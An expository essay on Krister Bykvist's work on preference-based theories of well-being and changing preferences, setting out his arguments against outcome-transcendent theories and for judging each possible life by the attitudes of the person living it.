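# Krister Bykvist on Preferentialism, Changing Preferences and Well-Being

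## Preference-based ethics and Bykvist's 1998 thesis

Krister Bykvist is a Swedish moral philosopher at Stockholm University and the Institute for Futures Studies who previously worked at Jesus College, Oxford. His doctoral thesis, *Changing Preferences* (Uppsala, 1998), examines how changes in people's preferences affect preferentialism, a family of theories that base moral considerations entirely on preferences.

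Preference utilitarianism, the best-known preferentialist theory, holds that preferences determine how good an outcome is, and that the values of the available outcomes determine what we should do. In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, the Lund philosopher Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen gives the usual formulation, that the right act is one that fulfils preferences at least as well as any alternative. Only intrinsic preferences count, meaning preferences for things for their own sake. A wish for money to pay for a holiday does not count, though the wish for the holiday may. Many preferentialists narrow this further, to the preferences people would have if they were rational and well informed.

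The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "preferentialism" more narrowly, for the view that only the satisfaction of preferences has intrinsic value. Bykvist's wider use leaves open what has this value, which is one of the main questions of his thesis.

### Change across time and across possible lives

Part of the appeal of these theories is that they defer to people about their own lives. Deference is easy when a person's attitudes agree. In *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, Bykvist (2022) distinguishes three ways they may differ: across times, across possible worlds (complete ways things might go), or across both.

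Rønnow-Rasmussen gives an everyday example of preferences changing over time. Tom has inherited his parents' house and does not mind whether he sells it. His sister once strongly opposed a sale but has recently become somewhat interested in selling. Her old preference was stronger than her new one. If only strength matters, Tom should keep the house, which would frustrate his sister's current preference for the sake of one she no longer has. That seems wrong to many people. But a rule that past preferences never count would also give no weight to deathbed wishes.

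A woman deciding whether to have a child illustrates change across possible lives. She will prefer her freedom if she remains childless and life with the child if she becomes a mother. At most one of these sets of preferences will ever exist, and her decision settles which, so the issue is not when a preference is held. Bykvist's later examples of choosing a career or a marriage work the same way.

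### What has the value: the thing wanted, or getting it?

Before asking which preferences count, a preferentialist has to say what they confer value on. Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996), in *Value Based on Preferences*, set out two answers in a paper written largely as a debate between its authors. Suppose people want the rainforest to survive, for its own sake. On the object-version, which Wlodek Rabinowicz defends, the survival of the rainforest is what has value, because people want it. On the satisfaction-version, which Jan Österberg defends, the value lies in people's wanting the rainforest to survive together with its surviving. "Satisfaction" here has nothing to do with a feeling, as Brännmark (1998), in *Deltagarmodellen för preferensutilitarism*, points out. It means only that what someone prefers comes about. (Bykvist later added the attitude-version, on which the favouring itself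 is good for a person because its object obtains.)

The two things occur together whenever people do want the forest to survive, and Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, grants that in their simplest forms the two versions may agree entirely about how well off anyone is. The distinction begins to matter once preferences can vary. Zinke observes in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that we can satisfy a preference either by changing the facts to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the facts.

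Suppose Nora, who has no interest in aniseed, is offered a pill that would give her a strong and lasting craving for aniseed drops, for their own sake. The pill has no side effects and comes with a bowl of the drops. On the satisfaction-version, the outcome in which she takes the pill contains something valuable that the other outcome lacks, namely a craving together with its object. She therefore has some reason to take it, and the same reasoning would favour producing any number of cravings that are easy to satisfy.

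On Rabinowicz's object-version, by contrast, actual preferences determine what is valuable, even in hypothetical cases. Suppose Nora in fact leaves the pill alone, and neither she nor anyone else cares whether she eats aniseed, even in the case where she would crave it. Then the drops would have been worthless in that case too, and she missed nothing by refusing. (The result changes if she also wants, for its own sake, that her wants be met, and Rabinowicz allows that people may have such a preference.) A simpler object-version, on which anything a person wants in an outcome is good in that outcome, implies that the pill adds value, as the satisfaction-version does. The theories differ in this case over whose preferences, held in which outcome, determine an outcome's value.

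### Favouring and preferring

The pill case also depends on what sort of attitude a craving is. A preference ranks two things without implying that either is good. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, gives the example of a headache, which most people prefer not to have. If wanting something just means preferring it to its absence, and if getting what one wants is good, then every hour without a headache adds something good to one's life. Worse, one could improve one's life by acquiring new wants of this kind just to satisfy them.

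Bykvist's remedy is to work with attitudes to single things. Someone who favours something has a positive orientation towards it, which means they tend to be motivated to bring it about, to be glad when it happens and to see it in a good light. Disfavouring is the corresponding negative orientation, and a person can also be neutral. He represents favouring by positive numbers, disfavouring by negative numbers and neutrality by zero. A headache might then get −5 and its absence 0. The person prefers having no headache, since 0 is greater than −5, but is only neutral about it, so they gain nothing positive when the preference is satisfied. The same preference could also hold between two things the person favours, at 10 and 5, or two they disfavour, at −5 and −10, and these are very different situations to be in.

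On this view, if Nora's new craving consists only in misery without the drops and indifference once she has them, then taking the pill and getting the drops leaves her at zero, where she started. The satisfaction-version supports taking the pill only if the pill would make her positively favour eating aniseed. It still leads to some odd recommendations, though fewer than before.

### Rabinowicz's case for the object-version

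Rabinowicz has several arguments against the satisfaction-version, and they are strong enough that Bykvist's eventual choice needs defending. Rabinowicz (1996), in *Värde grundat på preferens*, a shorter Swedish presentation of his side of the debate, starts with an argument about motivation. When nobody else is affected, and I am rational, well informed and have thought the matter over, the values a theory requires me to pursue should coincide with the goals I actually care about. Suppose I want to understand the theory of relativity, out of pure curiosity. On the object-version, understanding it is valuable, which matches my own view. On the satisfaction-version, only the fulfilment of my wish has value, and I may be indifferent to that.

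Rabinowicz adds a point adapted from the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler. A person whose only preference was that her preferences be satisfied would have no preferences to satisfy. The satisfaction-version therefore depends on people caring about things like forests, theories and friends, yet it denies that these things have intrinsic value. Rabinowicz asks why it should matter that we get what we want if everything we want is worthless.

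The object-version also fits some ordinary judgements about value better. It allows many distinct intrinsic values, one for each object of people's considered intrinsic preferences, and it allows things to be good without being good *for* anyone, such as a beautiful landscape in an empty region. And it answers a familiar objection to preference utilitarianism, that the rainforest would lose its value if people stopped caring about it. If we now want the forest to survive even if nobody cared about it, then on Rabinowicz's view its survival would be valuable in that case too.

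Rabinowicz credits Bykvist with an analogy for how value could depend on preferences yet stay the same when preferences differ. An external standard fixes the length we call "one metre". If we imagine a world with a longer standard, we do not conclude that a one-metre umbrella would have had a different length there. Actual preferences could similarly fix what is valuable in all possible worlds. When the philosopher Sven Danielsson objected that dependence requires variation, Rabinowicz conceded that treating a different world as the actual one yields a different set of values. Relative to whichever world is treated as actual, however, the values still hold across all worlds.

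The most damaging reply to Rabinowicz is that his theory may no longer be utilitarian. McNaughton and Garrard (1996) argued in a commentary on the joint paper that utilitarianism rests on a concern for how well individuals fare, and that this concern, more than any ideal of detachment, leads people to the satisfaction-version. On the object-version, a world without any preferences could be valuable. In another commentary, van Roojen (1996) noted that the theory can recommend decidedly anti-utilitarian choices where people want different things from what we actually want. For example, a possible population might have no interest in its rainforest and badly want farmland. If our actual preferences for such a case are strong enough, the theory implies that it would be better for the forest to stand and for everyone there to go without farmland. Rabinowicz can accept this as a claim about nature,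 but it is much harder to accept as a claim about how well those people's lives go.

His argument from motivation has lasted better. Van Weelden applies it to well-being. Someone who longs to meet the actor William Shatner cares about the meeting, and need not care about the combination of wanting to meet him and meeting him. If that combination is good for her whatever she thinks of it, the satisfaction version starts to resemble an objective list theory with only one good on its list. This is awkward for a theory whose appeal was that it based well-being on people's own concerns.

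### The argument of the thesis

In his 1998 thesis, Bykvist looks for a version of preference utilitarianism that fits closely with our intuitions about cases in which preferences change, across time or across the available outcomes. It should also fit into a consequentialist framework, in which the values of outcomes determine what we should do. A theory might easily meet one of these conditions and fail the other, for instance by adding a special rule for every awkward case.

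Part One of the thesis separates the object-version from the satisfaction-version, and then draws a further distinction. On an outcome-transcendent theory, what we should do may depend on how well an outcome matches preferences held *outside* that outcome. Outcome-bound theories do not allow this. A small example shows how much can turn on it. Suppose Maria can stay in the city or move to the country, and her attitudes to the two lives would be these:

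| | Life in the city | Life in the country |
|---|---|---|
| Her attitudes if she stays | 3 | 1 |
| Her attitudes if she moves | 4 | 5 |

A simple outcome-bound theory values each life by the attitude she would have to it while living it. The city gets 3 and the country 5, so she should move. A simple outcome-transcendent theory might add up all her possible attitudes to each life. The city then gets 3 + 4 = 7 and the country 1 + 5 = 6, so she should stay. Rabinowicz's view is also outcome-transcendent, since it uses actual preferences to value outcomes in which nobody would have them.

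Part Two is about outcome-bound theories, particularly those that exclude some preferences because of when they are held, or because they would exist only if the agent made a certain choice. Bykvist argues that theories of both kinds lack normative appeal and cannot be incorporated into a consequentialist framework. Their attraction is that ignoring past preferences would deal with the case of Tom's sister, and ignoring preferences that depend on the choice would deal with Nora's pill.

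One can reconstruct the worry about appeal with a nastier pill, which causes a torturing craving for something unobtainable. The craving would exist only if someone administered the pill. A theory that ignores all such preferences must ignore this one too, so it gives no grounds for objecting to the frustration the craving brings. As for the framework, a rule against counting past preferences makes an outcome's value depend on when one evaluates it. Selling the house next year might be a bad outcome while the sister still opposes it and a good one after she has changed her mind, although the course of events is the same. Similarly, if choice-dependent preferences do not count, a craving that Nora gets from a pill she chose would be ignored, while the same craving acquired by accident would count. An outcome's value would then vary with the agent's options, even if everything in the outcome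 stayed the same. Consequentialists normally want to settle the value of outcomes first, so that it can guide the choice.

In Part Three Bykvist argues that outcome-transcendent theories have implausible implications when preferences change, and that they cannot be constructed as consequentialist theories. Maria's case illustrates both problems. The 4, her attitude to city life *if she moves*, tips the balance towards the city. If she stays, neither she nor anyone else ever has that attitude, so it is hard to see how it could make her life in the city any better. If it does, the value of staying depends on something that is not part of what happens when she stays. A defender could write such facts into the description of the outcome ("Maria stays, and would have liked the city had she left"), but this comes close to giving up the idea that acts are to be judged by what they bring about. Bykvist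 notes in his 2007 paper that he also objected to Rabinowicz in the thesis that letting actual preferences fix value for every world has controversial meta-ethical implications.

Bykvist then argues that outcome-transcendent theories go together with the object-version, so the case against them gives a preference utilitarian good reason to choose the satisfaction-version instead. The connection is easy to see in one direction. A satisfaction consists of a preference and its object, so an outcome contains a satisfaction only if it contains the preference. The object-version provides no such guarantee. A surviving rainforest does not contain a preference, so the preference that makes it valuable could be anywhere, including in another possible world.

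"Could be" is weaker than "must be", though, and this step seems the most contestable. Van Roojen describes an object-version on which the things people want in a given world are good in that world, with no privilege for our actual preferences. Bykvist himself uses the object-version for convenience in his 2007 paper, while rejecting any role for attitudes from other worlds, and remarks that he could easily restate his theory as a satisfaction-version. Rabinowicz rejects an object-version of this outcome-bound kind because it would let intrinsic value vary from world to world, which he thinks the meaning of "intrinsic value" rules out. Van Roojen answers that "intrinsic" can mean either valuable for its own sake or valuable because of a thing's internal features alone, and that only the second kind of value has to stay constant. If that is right, a preferentialist can accept all of Bykvist's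 objections to outcome-transcendent theories and still keep the object-version, so the case for the satisfaction-version needs a different argument. Bykvist offered one in 2022, based on how attitudes change within a single life.

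## Why preferences that depend on the life chosen cause an inconsistency

Suppose a philosopher can either take a teaching post in Oxford or move to Sweden and become a professional folk fiddler, and she will come to prefer whichever life she chooses. Bykvist pairs this case with one about a bachelor who is thinking of getting married and will come to prefer whichever life he turns down. If he marries, he will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, decide that his own falls short, and prefer to be single. If he stays single, his standards will be less exacting and he will prefer to be married.

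In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Bykvist asked what it would be prudent to do in such cases. That depends on which life is better for the person. But if her preferences determine which life is better, the answer seems to depend on which life she goes on to lead. In later papers, Bykvist argued that the problem is worse, because two principles that look like natural parts of a preference-based theory of well-being contradict each other when attitudes depend on the life chosen.

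The difficulty also arises for theories that base well-being only partly on preferences. On an endorsement theory, a person's good consists of things that are worthwhile in themselves and that she endorses. If married and single life are equally worthwhile, an endorsement theorist may want preferences to break the tie, and then has to say which preferences. In *Happiness in a Flux?*, Bykvist (2010) finds a similar inconsistency in the idea that happiness depends partly on a person's own standards. His example is again the choice whether to have a child.

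### A grid for possible lives

Bykvist sets out a person's attitudes in a grid. Each row holds the attitudes she would have if she led one particular life, and each column holds her possible attitudes towards one life. As before, positive numbers stand for favouring, negative numbers for disfavouring and zero for neutrality. The career choice might look like this:

| | Philosopher's life | Fiddler's life |
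|---|---|---|
| Her attitudes as a philosopher | 0 | −2 |
| Her attitudes as a fiddler | 6 | 8 |

As a philosopher, she would be neutral about her own life and would disfavour the fiddler's. As a fiddler, she would favour both lives, but her own more. For the marriage dilemma, the husband's row could be −2 for married life and 0 for bachelor life, and the bachelor's row could be 8 for married life and 6 for bachelor life. Each man then gives the higher number to the life he does not have.

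We can call the person in each row a "possible self". In *Jagträd och välfärd*, a Swedish restatement of his position, Bykvist (2018) explains that the term is only shorthand for how the same person would feel if she led a given life.

Bykvist makes several simplifying assumptions to set other problems aside. The person has the same attitudes, at the same strength, throughout any one life, and all the lives are equally long. Her attitudes concern whole lives, not parts of them. Bykvist admits that this restriction is controversial, but he thinks attitudes to a whole life deserve priority because they take account of how its parts fit together and unfold over time. She exists in every life compared and has some attitude to each of them. Her attitudes have already passed whatever tests a theory imposes, such as being rational, self-regarding and autonomous. "Rational" here means only that her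 preferences within each life are coherent.

The argument for inconsistency uses only the signs of the numbers and their order within each row. So far, an 8 in one row need not stand for a stronger attitude than a 6 in another.

### Two principles and a contradiction

According to the first principle, World-Bound Well-Being, a life is good for a person if and only if she would favour it while leading it. According to the second, Comparative Endorsement, one life is better for a person than another only if she would prefer it while leading at least one of the two. It seems odd to call a life better for someone if she would not prefer it in either life.

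A person might have to choose between a demanding profession, which would make her hard to please, and a quiet life, which would make her easy to please. Whichever she chose, she would think the profession was the better life.

| | Profession | Quiet life |
|---|---|---|
| Her attitudes in the profession | 0 | −2 |
| Her attitudes in the quiet life | 8 | 6 |

By World-Bound Well-Being, the quiet life is good for her because she would favour it while leading it, and the profession is not good for her because she would be neutral about it while leading it. A life that is good for her is better for her than one that is not, so the quiet life is better for her. But she would prefer the profession whichever life she led, by 0 to −2 in the profession and by 8 to 6 in the quiet life. By Comparative Endorsement, then, the quiet life is not better for her, which contradicts the earlier conclusion.

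The two selves in this example agree about which life to prefer, and the contradiction arises because one of the lives would lead her to view both more favorably. The career choice and the marriage dilemma would not produce the contradiction, because in each of them every life has one self who prefers it, and Comparative Endorsement then permits either verdict.

Bykvist's 2007 version of the argument used a different second premise, Pair-Wise Dominance. On this principle, if a person would prefer one life to another in both of them, then the first life is better for her. Applied to the same grid, it makes the profession better, while World-Bound Well-Being implies that the profession cannot be better. The weakness of this version is that Pair-Wise Dominance causes trouble without any help from World-Bound Well-Being. Take three lives, with these rankings from best to worst:

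| Life she leads | Her ranking |
|---|---|
| A | C, A, B |
| B | A, B, C |
| C | B, C, A |

In both A and B she prefers A to B, so A is better for her than B. By the same reasoning, B is better for her than C, and C is better for her than A. Each of the three lives is therefore worse than another, although her preferences within each life are transitive. Bykvist grants that philosophers disagree about whether circular betterness is possible, but it would leave a prudent person with no best option. A critic could therefore blame the original contradiction on Pair-Wise Dominance alone.

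In 2010 Bykvist replaced this premise with Comparative Endorsement, which states only a necessary condition for one life being better than another. In the three-life case it implies that B is not better than A, C is not better than B, and A is not better than C. A theory can meet all three conditions by ranking the lives as equally good, which avoids the cycle. But the new premise is stronger in one respect, and this is where it is most vulnerable. When both selves are indifferent between two lives, Comparative Endorsement implies that neither life is better, whereas Pair-Wise Dominance implies nothing about which is better.

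Bykvist's own way out is to keep World-Bound Well-Being and give up the comparative principle. He first considers several ways of avoiding that choice.

### Better-informed attitudes

Counting only fully informed and rational attitudes would not necessarily remove the conflict. What a person would want with full information still depends on her character and temperament, and the choices in question may change both. Bykvist therefore sees no reason to expect that all the person's possible selves would agree.

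In a more careful version of the proposal, each self learns how they would feel about every life if they were living it. The bachelor might see no point in marrying if he learned that he would not favour being married once he was. Bykvist accepts this for attitudes that are conditional on their own persistence. For example, the bachelor may want to be married only if he would still want it once married. Bykvist guesses that many people now think of marriage this way.

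Personal ideals are different. Someone who regards marriage as sacred may want to be married whether or not he would later care about it. Similarly, a person may want to be honest and healthy in the future even if she will have become dishonest and lazy by then. Learning that she would lose this attitude gives her no reason to drop it now, so her preferences could still differ between possible lives even if she were better informed. One such case is enough for the contradiction to remain, since both principles are supposed to hold for everyone.

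An endorsement theorist could guarantee agreement by defining ideal attitudes as those of someone who knew all the facts about value and cared only about what is objectively desirable. Bykvist replies that the attitudes would then be redundant, because the objective facts would already determine what is good for the person. The attitudes could not break ties either, because an ideal self of this kind would always be indifferent between two equally worthwhile lives.

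Another suggestion is to use the ideal preferences a person has when she makes her choice. Bykvist asks which choice this means, since people make many, and why her present preferences should settle how well off she will be later. The proposal also doesn't apply to an unborn child whose possible futures we want to compare, because the child is not making a choice.

### Deferring to actual preferences

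Another proposal is that the preferences a person actually has determine the value of all her possible lives. On this view, the academic life is better for the philosopher if she goes to Oxford, and the fiddler's life is better for her if she goes to Sweden. There is no contradiction, because she will make only one of these choices, but which life is better for her depends on which choice she makes.

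Bykvist objects that a life could then be better for someone even though it would not be better for her if she led it. Suppose the bachelor stays single. By his actual preferences, married life is better for him. But if he had married, his actual preferences would have been those of the husband, and married life would have been worse for him. This is very hard to accept if "better for him" is supposed to mean that he would be better off.

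He also argues that the shifting verdicts interfere with deliberation. To find out whether Oxford is the right choice, the philosopher would have to know whether she will choose it. If she believes that she will, she has nothing left to deliberate about, and if she believes that she won't, Oxford is no longer a serious possibility for her. She can still work out what the theory would imply about each choice if she made it, as a defender might point out, but this gives her little help in deciding. Each choice would be right if she made it, even though she would be neutral about her life in Oxford and would favour her life in Sweden.

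The bachelor is in a worse position, since whichever option he chooses is wrong and the other is right. Bykvist (2007), in *Violations of Normative Invariance*, argues that it is not in itself paradoxical for an act's rightness to depend on whether someone performs it. Howard-Snyder (2008), in *Damned If You Do; Damned If You Don't!*, goes further and offers five counterexamples to the principle that rules out such dependence. But Bykvist finds unavoidable wrongdoing of the bachelor's kind especially troublesome.

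Spencer makes a similar distinction in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, which discusses whether we ought to create happy people. He accepts that an act can be permissible only if the agent chooses it, as the philosopher's options would be, but denies that an act can be permissible only if she does *not* choose it, because whatever makes an act permissible should still hold when she performs it.

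The theory could count an act as right whenever its outcome would be at least as good as the alternatives if the agent performed it. Bykvist calls such acts "ratifiable". Under this definition, what is right no longer shifts with the agent's choice. But neither option in the marriage dilemma is ratifiable, and Bykvist thinks that one of them must be right.

The demand that people should always be able to comply with a theory may also be too strong. In *Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable?*, Gustafsson (2019) adopts a version of this demand and credits Bykvist with the reason for it, which is that a theory cannot guide people who are unable to comply with it. Gustafsson argues that ordinary consequentialism does not meet the demand. In his example, a selfish person becomes an investment banker and does good worth 1. He would have done good worth 2 as a voluntary worker, so becoming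 a banker was wrong. But he would have chosen voluntary work only if he had been more altruistic, and in that case he would have given away enough as a banker to do good worth 3. So voluntary work would also have been wrong if he had chosen it.

The example relies on delicate assumptions about what would have been different if he had chosen otherwise, and the marriage dilemma does not. Still, if Gustafsson is right, a theory can fail this test even when the values it assigns to outcomes are stable. The objection that a life could be better for someone without being better for her to lead is stronger, because it concerns well-being directly.

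A defender can make the verdicts stable by letting "actual" always refer to our world, as Rabinowicz does by analogy with the metre. Bykvist calls this rigidified actualism and raises two objections. First, we sometimes want to compare the lives open to a child whom nobody in fact conceived, and that child has no actual preferences. Second, the value of a person's life in very different circumstances would depend on the preferences she happens to have here, however much her personality would have changed. Preference-based theory was appealing partly because it adapts to such changes. Rigidified actualism would also not help someone who is still choosing, because she does not yet know which of her possible selves will be the actual one.

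### Relative verdicts and pure comparisons

A standard way to remove a contradiction is to relativize the claims that conflict. Relative to her attitudes in the profession, neither life in the earlier example is good, but the profession is better. Relative to her attitudes in the quiet life, both lives are good, and the profession is still better. These claims are consistent, but Bykvist objects that we also want to know what is good for her without qualification. He says little more than this and calls relativization a last resort. A committed relativist could reply that there is no unqualified fact about what is good for her. The drawback of that reply is clearest in the career choice, where the philosopher would learn only that Oxford is better relative to one set of attitudes and Sweden is better relative to the other.

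Many economists would drop World-Bound Well-Being instead. On their view, talk of a life being good or bad for someone has no place in the theory, and only comparisons between lives matter. Bykvist replies with this case:

| | First life | Second life |
|---|---|---|
| Her attitudes in the first life | −20 | −20 |
| Her attitudes in the second life | 20 | 20 |

Whichever life she leads, she is indifferent between the two. If only comparative attitudes count, the lives are equally good for her. Yet she would detest the first life if she led it and love the second if she led that one. Comparative Endorsement implies that the second life is not better, since neither self prefers it, so the case is a counterexample to that principle too.

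In the case of the profession and the quiet life, a comparativist could say that the quiet life would bring regret, and that preventing regret matters more than giving people something they favour. She can't say that here, because the person would have nothing to regret in either life. The comparativist could still reject the description of the case by denying that the zero point is meaningful, so that a row of −20s and a row of 20s express the same indifference. But then she could not distinguish someone who hates every life they might have had from someone who would be glad of any of them.

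### Counting attitudes from other lives

Another way to get a stable value for each life is to combine all the attitudes in its column, as in the outcome-transcendent approach to Maria's choice between city and country. Including every logically possible attitude would not work, because every possible favouring has a possible disfavouring of equal strength. A narrower version includes only the attitudes a person would have in the lives open to her.

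Suppose that in each of two lives she would be neutral about the first and would favour the second at 20. The second is clearly better for her. Now a third life becomes available, in which she would have quite different attitudes to the first two:

| | First life | Second life |
|---|---|---|
| Her attitudes in the first life | 0 | 20 |
| Her attitudes in the second life | 0 | 20 |
| Her attitudes in the third life | 50 | 5 |
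| Column sum | 50 | 45 |

On these sums, the first life now ranks above the second. As in Maria's case, attitudes that she has in neither of the lives under comparison have changed the result. These attitudes are no better informed or more rational than the others, and Bykvist sees no reason why they should affect the comparison.

Giving extra weight to the attitude a person has to the life she is actually leading does not solve the problem, because a large enough number will overcome any fixed weight. If that attitude counts double here, the totals become 50 and 65, and the second life is better again. But raising the third self's 50 to 100 reverses the result.

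Summing the columns also gives the wrong result for the life she would detest and the life she would love. Both columns add up to zero, so the lives count as equally good.

### Regret

The objections so far concern attitudes the person would have in lives she does not lead. The attitudes she has toward those alternatives within the life she does lead are harder to dismiss, because they are part of that life. Bykvist discusses an example from the philosopher Dennis McKerlie, who defended a theory that takes account of regret. A man is satisfied with his career but deeply regrets that he never managed to write a book that did justice to his best ideas. This regret surely makes some difference to how well his life has gone.

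Suppose a person's attitudes to lives A and B are (5, 2) if she leads A, and (10, 5) if she leads B. Whichever life she led, her attitude to it would be 5, but in both cases she would prefer A. This preference might seem to break the tie and make A better for her. Bykvist measures the regret in a life by the gap between her attitude to that life and her attitude to the alternative she ranks highest. Regret is 0 in A and 5 in B.

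Now add a third life, C:

| | Life A | Life B | Life C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her attitudes in A | 5 | 2 | 20 |
| Her attitudes in B | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The regret in A rises to 15, while the regret in B stays at 5, so B is now better for her than A. The only change in either life is her attitude to something that happens in neither of them. C need not be a life that anyone could bring about. If regret is more than a tie-breaker, and we subtract it from the value of the life, A has a value of −10 although she would favour it while leading it, which violates World-Bound Well-Being.

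It might seem better to ignore C when comparing A with B, and to count only the regret that each of these lives would involve about the other. Bykvist shows that this leads back to a cycle:

| | Life A | Life B | Life C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her attitudes in A | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Her attitudes in B | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Her attitudes in C | 5 | 15 | 10 |

She would favour each life to degree 10 while leading it. If we compare just A and B, she would have regrets only in B, so A is better. In the same way, B is better than C, and C is better than A. If we instead measure regret against the best of all the alternatives, it is 5 in every life, so the lives remain tied.

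Bykvist's main reply to McKerlie is that a separate measure of regret is unnecessary. The numbers in the grid represent attitudes to whole lives, so they should reflect how the man feels about having his career together with his regret about the book, not just how he feels about the career. If the regret is painful, his attitude to his life as a whole should already reflect this, and subtracting it again would count it twice. If two lives both get 5, he then regards them as equally good with the regret included.

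This reply deals with regret as an unpleasant experience, but it assumes that only attitudes to whole lives count. If attitudes to parts of a life also contributed to well-being, the man's regret about the book might matter separately. The reply also does not cover someone who would have preferred another life but feels no pain about it. In that case Bykvist denies that any harm remains, asking how missing a preferred life can make her life worse if it causes no unwanted feelings.

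McKerlie also suggested that it might be bad in itself for comparative preferences to go unfulfilled. Bykvist points out that even a person who has her favourite life prefers her second choice to her third and gets neither. It would be absurd to count this against her life. Counting only the absence of higher-ranked lives avoids that result, but a defender of the proposal again has to explain what is bad about missing a better life if one doesn't mind missing it.

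The last version Bykvist considers counts every unfulfilled favouring as a loss. Someone who has the life she values at 30, and misses two others she values at 20 and 10, would then have a total of zero, even though she has the life she wanted most. He replies that "the absence of a good does not make a bad."

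## Judging each possible life by the attitudes of the person living it

Bykvist proposes that how good a life is for a person depends only on her attitude to that life while she is living it. This excludes attitudes from other lives and separate measures of regret, leaving one number in each column of the grid. These numbers run from the top left corner to the bottom right, and in 2010 he called the view "Diagonal well-being".

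On this view, a life is good for a person if she would favour it while leading it, bad if she would disfavour it, and neutral if she would be neutral about it. The stronger her favour or disfavour, the better or worse the life. If u(A, B) is how favourable her attitude to life B would be if she led life A, then A is better for her than B if and only if u(A, A) is greater than u(B, B). Her attitude to B while leading A, or to A while leading B, makes no difference.

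Here is the marriage dilemma again:

| | Married life | Bachelor life |
|---|---|---|
| His attitudes as a husband | −2 | 0 |
| His attitudes as a bachelor | 8 | 6 |

We compare −2 with 6, so bachelor life is better for him, even though as a bachelor he would rank married life higher. In another version of the dilemma, which Bykvist gives in his Swedish paper, the husband gives married life 10 and bachelor life 15, while the bachelor gives them −5 and −10. Each again prefers the other life, but married life is now better, because we compare 10 with −10.

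The verdict is also the same whichever life he goes on to lead. If he marries, it is still true that he would have favoured bachelor life at 6 had he stayed single, and if he stays single, that he would have disfavoured married life at −2 had he married. The husband and the bachelor could therefore agree from the grid about which of them was better off, despite their opposite preferences.

The original problem seemed to require a single point of view from which to judge all the possible lives. David Sobel's example of an Amish life, from his work on full-information theories of well-being, suggests that there may be no such point of view. Some Amish lives are experienced as they are partly because the people living them don't know what other lives have to offer, so someone who had experienced all the alternatives could not experience an Amish life in that way. The diagonal view doesn't need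 anyone to judge all the lives, because it uses only the Amish self's attitude to Amish life and the city self's attitude to city life.

### Bricker's earlier version

Bykvist credits the American philosopher Phillip Bricker with inspiring the idea. In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) describes a would-be philosopher whose only job offer is in the Black Hills of Wyoming. His alternative is to drive a taxi in New York. He dislikes the thought of country living and would still dislike it as a taxi driver. But if he moved, he would soon prefer the lowing of cattle to the honking of horns, and he would be far more satisfied with his life there than he would be with his life as a driver.

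Bricker takes prudence to mean satisfying one's own preferences as well as possible, and he notices that "one's own preferences" is ambiguous. It could mean the preferences the man actually has, in which case the driver was prudent to stay in New York, because he ranks his own life above the one in Wyoming. It could also mean the preferences he would have in each life. In that case we compare the philosopher's satisfaction in Wyoming with the driver's in New York, and moving was the prudent choice. Bricker adopts the second reading, which gives the same formula as Bykvist's.

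He also considers adding up the evaluations made by all the people the man could have become, but rejects this for a blunter reason than Bykvist's. For every mistake a person might have made, there is a possible version of that person who made it, and he asks, "Why should I care how such counterparts would evaluate my life?"

Bricker's numbers represent preferences between possible worlds, so he has to assume that the zero on one possible self's scale corresponds to the zero on another's, whereas Bykvist's represent favouring and disfavouring, which have a natural zero in neutrality.

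### Comparing attitudes between possible selves

The argument for inconsistency used only the signs of the numbers and their order within each row. Diagonal well-being requires comparing numbers from different rows. If a fiddler would favour her life at 8 and a philosopher would favour hers at 3, some fact must make the first attitude stronger, although nobody will ever have both attitudes.

Bricker thinks comparing a person's attitudes across possible lives is no more problematic than comparing them across times, since people can change as much within one life as they vary between possible lives. This should persuade anyone who already accepts comparisons across time, but a thorough sceptic will reject both kinds of comparison.

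Bykvist's own defence of comparing how strongly two possible selves favour their lives rests on two assumptions. The first is that we can compare how strongly each self prefers one thing to another. The second is that neutrality is the same level for both. How strongly a person favours something is then how strongly she prefers it to something she is neutral about. If the fiddler prefers her own life to a life she is neutral about by 8, and the philosopher does so by only 3, the fiddler favours her own life more than the philosopher favours hers. They don't have to be neutral about the same life.

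The second assumption seems fairly safe. Bykvist describes a neutral attitude toward something as having no motivation for or against it, feeling no pleasure or displeasure at the thought of it, and having no impression that it is good or bad. It is hard to see how one person's neutral attitude could be higher than another's. The first assumption is more doubtful, because motivation, pleasure and apparent value may not vary together. A placid philosopher might work harder to keep her life than an excitable fiddler would, yet take less pleasure in it. We would then have to decide which of these determines the strength of the attitude. Bykvist leaves this open so that his argument can apply to many kinds of attitude-sensitive theory.

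Bykvist points out, however, that his theory doesn't require a measure of how *much* better off one possible self is than another. For one life to be better for a person than another, it is enough that her attitude to it would be more favourable.

Suppose we can't have even that, and can compare only the signs of her attitudes. A life she would favour is still better than one she would be neutral about, which is better than one she would disfavour. This settles the marriage dilemma (−2 against 6), the choice between Oxford and Sweden (0 against 8), and the choice between the profession and the quiet life (0 against 6). World-Bound Well-Being is also unaffected, since it doesn't require comparing strengths. But we can no longer rank two lives that she would favour, or two that she would disfavour. This is a serious loss, because many of people's big choices are between lives they would like.

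### When the better life is ranked lower

A general requirement that the man prefer the better life, at least while he is living it, would have strange results, though many people will find it intuitive. It would imply that neither bachelor life nor married life is better for him, since he prefers to be married when he is a bachelor and single when he is a husband. This would hold even if he would like one life and dislike the other.

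It is also more demanding than Comparative Endorsement, which is satisfied if either self prefers the better life. So Bykvist's counterexample to that principle, in which a person would detest one life and love the other, applies here too.

The harder cases are those where all the selves agree. Bykvist accepts that agreed preferences do not always settle which life is better, but says that they do when the selves share the same pattern of attitudes. One of the patterns he lists is favouring both lives, but the first more strongly. This seems to concede too much. A grid from Bykvist's 2007 paper has exactly this pattern:

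| | Life A | Life B |
|---|---|---|
| Her attitudes in A | 10 | 5 |
| Her attitudes in B | 20 | 10 |

In both lives she prefers A, but the diagonal entries are both 10, so the lives are equally good for her. If we raise her attitudes in B to 30 towards A and 20 towards B, B becomes the better life, by 20 to 10, although she would still prefer A whichever life she led. Leading B would just make her more enthusiastic about both lives. Bykvist has to insist that this greater enthusiasm is a real benefit to her, because he cannot say, as he can in the marriage dilemma, that the alternative is a life she would dislike. His position is coherent, but I suspect that fewer people will find it obvious here.

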